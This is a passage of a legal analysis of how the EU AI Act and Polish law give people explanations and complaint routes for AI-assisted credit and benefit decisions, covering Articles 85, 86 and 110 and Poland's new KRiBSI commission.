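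Article 111 exempts providers and deployers of high-risk systems that are on the market before the high-risk rules begin, unless the systems' design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this means Article 86 does not apply to any system now in use, and many will remain exempt after December 2027. Later copies of an unchanged model are exempt too, so a bank could start using a 2027 product in 2029 without having to explain its decisions under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

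Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, gave the example of hiring software. According to Shadow AI Watch, she said that a system sold before the deadline "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless someone substantially alters it.

Two Bulgarian cases have brought Article 86 before the Court of Justice. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) describes a telecoms company's claim against a customer over unpaid bills. The customer argued that Article 86 covered the automatic calculation of his fees, although billing is not on the Annex III list. In the other case, about the expert's software, the Bulgarian court also asked whether it could seek a ruling on provisions that did not yet apply. Smith (2026), in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*, argued in May that neither case could succeed on Article 86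 at that stage.

### The Polish right to an explanation of credit decisions

Bank customers in Poland already have a right to learn why a decision was made, separate from the AI Act. The Polish parliament created it in February 2019 by adding Article 70a to the Banking Law in a set of GDPR-related amendments, and it took effect on 4 May. According to EDRi's *Poland* (2019), an article that Panoptykon contributed, the foundation proposed the change and fought for it. Businesses had had a similar right for several years, and Klicki and Szymielewicz saw no reason to treat consumers worse.

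A consumer can ask for the factors, including personal data, that affected the bank's assessment of their creditworthiness. The right applies whether or not the bank used AI, and even if it approved the loan. Klicki and Szymielewicz argued that it is often hard to separate the computer's assessment from the analyst's decision, because the analyst may lack the time or skill to question the result. The coalition later used much the same reasoning to object to the word "solely" in the GDPR.

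Their article includes a sample answer. It tells a customer that the bank counted against her:

- a fixed-term contract and occasional work;
- her income in relation to two children and a dependent parent;
- a loan repayment more than 60 days late;
- an unauthorised overdraft.

The bank has to give the income figure it used, not just write "income", so that the customer can notice an error such as a missing zero. Klicki and Szymielewicz also hoped that individual answers would help show whether scoring models disadvantaged groups such as single mothers or foreigners.

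This hope depends on banks giving proper answers and on somebody collecting them. UKNF, the office of Poland's financial supervisor, has issued a detailed communication on how lenders carry out Article 70a. But the Polish right is still better evidence of what a law can require than of what banks do, because there appears to be no public count of how many customers ask for an explanation or receive a useful one.

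### A refused loan

Suppose a woman in Poland applies for a consumer loan in December 2026. A credit agency's AI system gives her a low score, a bank employee looks at the score for two minutes, and the bank refuses the loan. Several laws affect what she can find out.

| Law | Does it help her? | What must she be told? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Yes, if the bank drew strongly on the score | The agency must explain how it used her data to produce the score |
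| Polish Banking Law, Article 70a | Yes, whatever part AI played | The bank must give the factors and personal data that affected its assessment |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Yes, once Polish law puts it into effect | The bank must explain its assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing |
| AI Act, Article 26(11) | No, not before December 2027 | The bank would have to tell her that it used a high-risk AI system |
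| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not yet, and later only where other EU law leaves a gap | The bank would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of its decision |

The Consumer Credit Directive is the newest of these laws to take effect. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026 (Huertas, 2024). It covers credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data, and does not require them to be solely automated. Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II* explains that customers can also give the lender their view and ask for a review of the decision.

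A directive normally binds a private bank only through national law, and Poland's new consumer credit act was still a draft in February 2026, three months after the deadline for adopting it. In *Stanowisko Związku Przedsiębiorców i Pracodawców po konferencji uzgodnieniowej dot. projektu ustawy* (2026), the business association ZPP warned that parts of the draft would make legal credit harder to get.

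For now, the woman's best course is to write to both companies. The bank can tell her which income figure it used and whether it counted a late repayment. But if it relied mainly on the agency's score, it may be unable to explain that score. Nizioł expects the same difficulty under Article 86 when a bank has no access to the other company's method. The agency knows its own method, and the two rulings give her a good case for demanding that the agency explain it.

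### Does Article 86 add anything?

Nizioł argues that Article 86 applies more broadly than Article 22 of the GDPR. It covers partly automated decisions and systems that use no personal data, and on Nizioł's reading, companies as well as individuals can invoke it. Since affected people judge for themselves whether a decision harms their rights, Nizioł expects the article to cover almost every decision made with high-risk AI.

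AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) is more sceptical. The SCHUFA ruling had already extended the GDPR to some partly automated decisions, and Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR does. Companies can also use the filter to argue that their systems are not high-risk. The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling, ten months after the paper, strengthened this argument.

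AlgoSoc still sees a use for Article 86. A welfare office may use an algorithm to flag people for suspected fraud, and officials then investigate them. The GDPR right will often not apply, because people make the later decisions. Article 86 might apply, and a claimant could then ask the office for an explanation without going to court.

Whether Article 86 applies here depends on how much influence the AI system must have had on the decision. If the decision must be based "mainly" on the system's output, as the preamble says, a claimant whose case an official has thoroughly investigated falls outside Article 86 as well, and the article adds little for people whose personal data a system has used. The broader reading seems better, because Article 86 requires deployers to explain the system's role, which suggests that the role can vary, and a preamble cannot override the article itself. On that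 reading, Nizioł is right about the article's reach, but AlgoSoc is right that it will matter little in credit, where other laws already provide most of the protection.

### What would a useful explanation contain?

BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) proposes what deployers should tell people. BEUC, the European federation of national consumer organisations, wants an explanation to cover the system's purpose, the types of personal data and the specific data it used, any other inputs, and how these led to the result. This would restore much of the coalition's list, including the input data that the negotiators left out of Article 86.

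BEUC judges an explanation by whether the person can use it to recognise a breach of their rights and decide what to do about it. The woman who was refused a loan could use her income figure this way, because she can compare it with her payslip. BEUC also hopes explanations could reveal biased data or poor testing. That is less realistic, since a bank may not know about such faults and has little reason to volunteer them. An outside investigator with access to the system is more likely to find them.

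The paper asks the EU for guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. A deployer that refused to explain would have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. Article 86 sets no deadline, whereas the GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to answer a request. Guidelines can encourage prompt answers but cannot add duties that the article lacks. BEUC accepts that lawmakers may have to amend the Act if guidance does not work.

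## Can a person, or a group acting for many, challenge an AI system?

The coalition's 2022 amendments would have added a title to the AI Act called "Rights of affected persons". Under it, a benefit claimant could have complained to the authorities that enforce the Act, and claimed compensation, if an AI system wrongly marked her as a fraudster.

### Draft Articles 55a and 55c to 55f

Article 55a would have given people a right not to be subject to AI systems that the Act banned or that broke its other rules. EDRi and its partners saw this right as the baseline for every other challenge, because it would have turned duties such as human oversight into rights that a person could invoke. The article was also very broad. Read literally, it meant that a gap in a provider's paperwork would have violated the rights of everyone the system assessed.

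The other articles, in EDRi's wording, dealt with enforcement:

- **Article 55c:** A person could complain to the national authority where they lived or worked, or where the breach took place. The authority had to investigate and report the outcome within three months.
- **Article 55d:** A person could ask a non-profit public interest organisation to complain for them. The organisation could also complain without a mandate, meaning without anyone's instructions, and the authority had to respond within three months if the complaint looked plausible on its face.
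- **Article 55e:** A person could go to court against an authority's binding decision, or if the authority did not deal with the complaint or report back within three months.
- **Article 55f:** A person could sue the deployer and claim compensation for financial or other harm.

The coalition argued that existing law left victims with too much to prove. The deployer holds the records, the systems are complex, and the victim may not know that AI was involved. Discrimination law also has gaps. EU law bans racial discrimination in social security, for example, but its rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only work and training. None of these rules bans discrimination based on poverty, so a fraud-detection program could concentrate on poor districts without necessarily breaking them. Even where the law applies, it is hard to show that an apparently neutral program disadvantages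 one group without data on how it treats everyone else.

The coalition overstated the gap in data protection law. The GDPR's limit to "solely" automated decisions does not apply to its rights to complain, sue and claim compensation, which cover any unlawful use of personal data. The draft also did little to ease the burden of proof. A person who sued under Article 55f would still have had to prove the breach and the harm, though the coalition's proposed rights to notice and explanation would have given them more information to help do so.

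### What does an authority owe someone who complains?

The Parliament's 2023 text adopted much of the complaint procedure but left out Article 55a and the right to compensation from the deployer. The negotiators then removed the authority's duty to report back and the right to take the authority to court. The final rules on complaints are in Article 85.

| | Coalition's draft | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
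|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a right not to be subject to unlawful systems? | Yes | No | No |
| Who can complain? | Affected people, and public interest organisations with or without a mandate | People and groups of people, about a system that relates to them | Any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach |
| What must the authority do? | Investigate and report the outcome within three months | Report on progress and the outcome | Take the complaint into account and follow its own procedure |
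| Can the complainant sue an inactive authority? | Yes, after three months | Yes, after three months | Only if other law allows it |
| Is there a new right to compensation? | Yes, from the deployer | No | No |
| Can an organisation sue a company for many people? | No | Yes, for consumers | Yes, for consumers |

Under Article 85, the market surveillance authority does not have to investigate every complaint, answer the complainant or finish by a certain date. This approach comes from product-safety law, where a complaint about a dangerous toaster mainly helps inspectors decide what to check. The toaster's buyer can still get a refund from the shop, but a rejected job applicant has no equivalent remedy.

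The GDPR gives complainants more rights than the AI Act does. A data protection authority must tell them within three months how their complaint is progressing or how it ended, and they can go to court if it does not. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled that courts must be able to fully review the authority's decision on a complaint.

In their April 2024 verdict, Amnesty International and its partners said that the new complaint right "lacks teeth" because it was unclear how well the authorities would enforce the Act. They also objected that public interest organisations could not complain. This seems too pessimistic, because Article 85 is open to any "natural or legal person", and a foundation such as Panoptykon is a legal person and can complain without first finding a victim. But they were right that the Act, unlike the GDPR, gives people no right to have an organisation represent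 them.

People have been able to complain under Article 85 since 2 August 2026, though there is little they can complain about yet. A worker can report an employer for using a banned emotion recognition system, but nobody can report a welfare office for failing to write a fundamental rights impact assessment until that duty begins in December 2027.

### Article 110 and group actions

Article 110 adds the AI Act to the laws covered by the EU directive on representative actions. The directive lets approved bodies, mainly consumer organisations, sue a company on behalf of many consumers. The final Act goes further here than the coalition's draft, which would have let an organisation complain for someone or take the authority to court, but not sue the deployer for them.

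An approved body can ask a court to stop an unlawful practice without proving that any consumer lost money. It can also ask for compensation or refunds, but only where EU or national law already gives consumers a right to them. The AI Act contains no such right. If a bank scored loan applicants with an unlawful system, a consumer organisation would probably find it easier to stop the practice than to get money for the applicants the bank had refused.

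### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a separate law, the AI Liability Directive, to help victims claim compensation by easing their burden of proof. It would have allowed a court to order the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to hand over evidence. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases, the court could also have presumed that a breach had caused the system's harmful output. The company could have tried to disprove either presumption, and the victim would still have had to prove the damage.

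In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will fill part of the gap. It covers software, applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, and makes evidence easier to get. But it covers only physical and psychological injury, damaged property and lost data, so someone who loses a job, a loan or a benefit because of a wrong score cannot use it to recover the money.

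### The case for leaving redress to existing law

The preamble to the AI Act states that EU and national law already provide effective remedies. This view has considerable merit. A tribunal that hears benefit appeals can restore a payment whatever caused the mistake, and the claimant does not have to show that AI was involved. An authority that checks AI systems usually has neither the power nor the expertise to decide who qualifies for a disability pension. If it also had to rule on individual cases, it might contradict the tribunal.

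Discrimination law also eases the burden of proof in many cases. Once a victim shows facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or authority has to prove that there was none.

Under Article 55f, a small employer that bought a recruitment program in good faith might have had to compensate applicants for a fault that only the provider could have found. The coalition's draft lacked the GDPR's defence, which lets an organisation avoid paying if it proves that it was not in any way responsible for the harm.

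The main weakness of existing remedies is that they usually deal with one person at a time, and only with people who realise something has gone wrong. A successful appeal corrects one decision but leaves the system running.

### Six hundred benefit claimants

Suppose in 2029 a Polish town hall starts using a newly developed AI program to look for housing benefit fraud. The program wrongly flags 600 claimants, and officials stop their payments after a quick look at each file.

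All 600 claimants and Panoptykon can complain to the market surveillance authority. The authority can investigate whether the town hall assessed the risks and supervised the program properly, but it cannot award compensation. The claimants can also complain to the data protection authority, which has to tell them what happened to their complaint.

To get the payments back, each claimant has to appeal to a local government appeals board, normally within 14 days, and then, if necessary, to an administrative court. The board only has to decide whether the person qualified for the benefit. All 600 could win their appeals without anyone looking at the program, which could keep flagging other people.

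Claimants can sue the town hall for compensation under the GDPR if it used their data unlawfully, or under Polish law on harm caused by public authorities. They have to prove harm, such as debts they ran up when the payments stopped. The town hall's summary of its impact assessment might help them if it shows that officials knew about the risk.

The directive on representative actions is unlikely to help, because it covers harm that traders do to consumers. A town hall that decides who gets a benefit is exercising public power, not trading. The company that supplied the program is a trader, so an organisation could try to sue it, but the claimants never dealt with that company and the argument is untested.

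Polish law also lets ten or more people with similar claims bring a group action over a wrongful act, so the 600 could ask a court to establish that the town hall was liable. They would have to sue separately over being called fraudsters, because the group procedure does not cover harm to a person's dignity or reputation. Article 110 therefore helps a bank's customers more than it helps people who depend on the state.

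### The complaint procedure in Polish law

Member states must set up the authorities that receive complaints under Article 85, and they decide most of the procedure. Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs published its first draft of an AI systems act in autumn 2024.

In March 2025 Poland's Ombudsman, Rzecznik Praw Obywatelskich (2025), criticised a revised version under which the person who complained would not be a party to the case. They would learn only that the new authority had received the complaint, opened a case and closed it. The Ombudsman considered this worse than the ordinary complaint about a Polish public office, which anyone can make and the office must normally answer within a month.

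The opinion also objected that the draft treated a victim much like a whistleblower who reports a breach of the law, although a victim may later want compensation. The Ombudsman therefore asked the ministry to reconsider whether complainants should be able to see the file, appeal against the decision and challenge the authority if it did nothing. The Ombudsman also asked the ministry to consider whether a finding against a company should make it easier to sue that company.

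Little of this appears in the Sejm's *Ustawa z dnia 11 czerwca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), the text that Poland's lower house passed and sent to the Senate. Any person or organisation can complain to the new Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI in Polish). Complainants must name or describe the system and explain why they suspect a breach. They must name the company or body responsible only if they can identify it, which is sensible because they may know little about the system.

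If KRiBSI sees a possible breach, it must open a case, which can last up to six months. Only the company or public body under investigation is a party. The articles on complaints leave out the three notices that were in the 2025 draft, so a complainant may hear nothing.

An organisation may still be able to join someone else's case through Poland's general code of administrative procedure, which applies where the AI act has no rule. The code lets social organisations ask to join when the public interest justifies it. KRiBSI could reply that the AI act already determines who takes part.

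Businesses get much better service from KRiBSI than people who complain do. For 150 zlotys, a company can ask KRiBSI whether its use of AI complies with the law. KRiBSI must answer within 30 days, or 60 in especially complicated cases, and is bound by its opinion. If it misses the deadline, the company's view of the law counts as the official opinion. KRiBSI has no comparable deadline for deciding whether to act on a complaint.

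KRiBSI can still do a lot for victims if it chooses to. When it finds a breach, it orders the offender to undo the effects within 14 days. It could interpret this order as requiring the town hall to reopen all 600 files. It also publishes its decisions, which victims could use as evidence in court, and it can give a court its opinion on a case in the public interest.

KRiBSI can also reach a settlement, in which the offender admits what happened and gets a fine 20% to 70% lower. The offender may promise to repair the damage, but the act does not require this, and the victims have no say in the settlement. KRiBSI cannot settle if the breach led to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or major disruption of critical infrastructure. It can still settle if the breach seriously violated fundamental rights, although the AI Act defines such violations as serious incidents.

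### The new Commission and its first complaints

President Karol Nawrocki had signed the act by 24 July, according to *Skargi na AI i piaskownice dla firm* (2026), an article in the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita. Most of the act took effect on 11 August.

KRiBSI consists of a chair, two deputies and four members chosen by the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms. The data protection authority and the Ombudsman have no seats. KRiBSI's staff are employees of the Ministry of Digital Affairs, though the act requires them to be independent when they work for KRiBSI. This could create a conflict of interest if somebody complains about one of the ministry's own systems.

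The choice of the first chair therefore mattered. In Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog's *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI* (2026), 22 organisations asked parliament to publish the names of the candidates and question them in public. Five days later, civil society representatives asked about KRiBSI's independence at the Senate's public hearing with Pamela Krzypkowska. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026), she said the first inspections would cover systems that assess emotions at work and apps that "undress" people in photographs. The AI Act now bans both, so KRiBSI can act against them before the rules on high-risk systems apply.

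The Sejm appointed Krzypkowska later in September. In a 30 September interview with Rzeczpospolita, *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), she argued that people design and train the "black box" and must answer for what it does. This is close to Szymielewicz's position in *Black-Boxed Politics*. According to the interview's headline, the first complaints were already coming in. There appears to be no public record of how many or what they were about.

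Those people acted before the complaint procedure opened. Nasz Dziennik's *Od środy można składać skargi na działanie systemów AI* (2026) reported that it opened on 28 October, the day KRiBSI gained the power to inspect organisations, open cases and impose fines. KRiBSI now has a complaints page on its website.

KRiBSI has also started recruiting its Social Council, an unpaid advisory body of 9 to 15 people. Foundations that work on AI or human rights can nominate candidates, but KRiBSI chooses the members. The council can ask KRiBSI to open a case and can pass on requests from others, so it may give organisations such as Panoptykon another way to seek action when a complaint goes unanswered.
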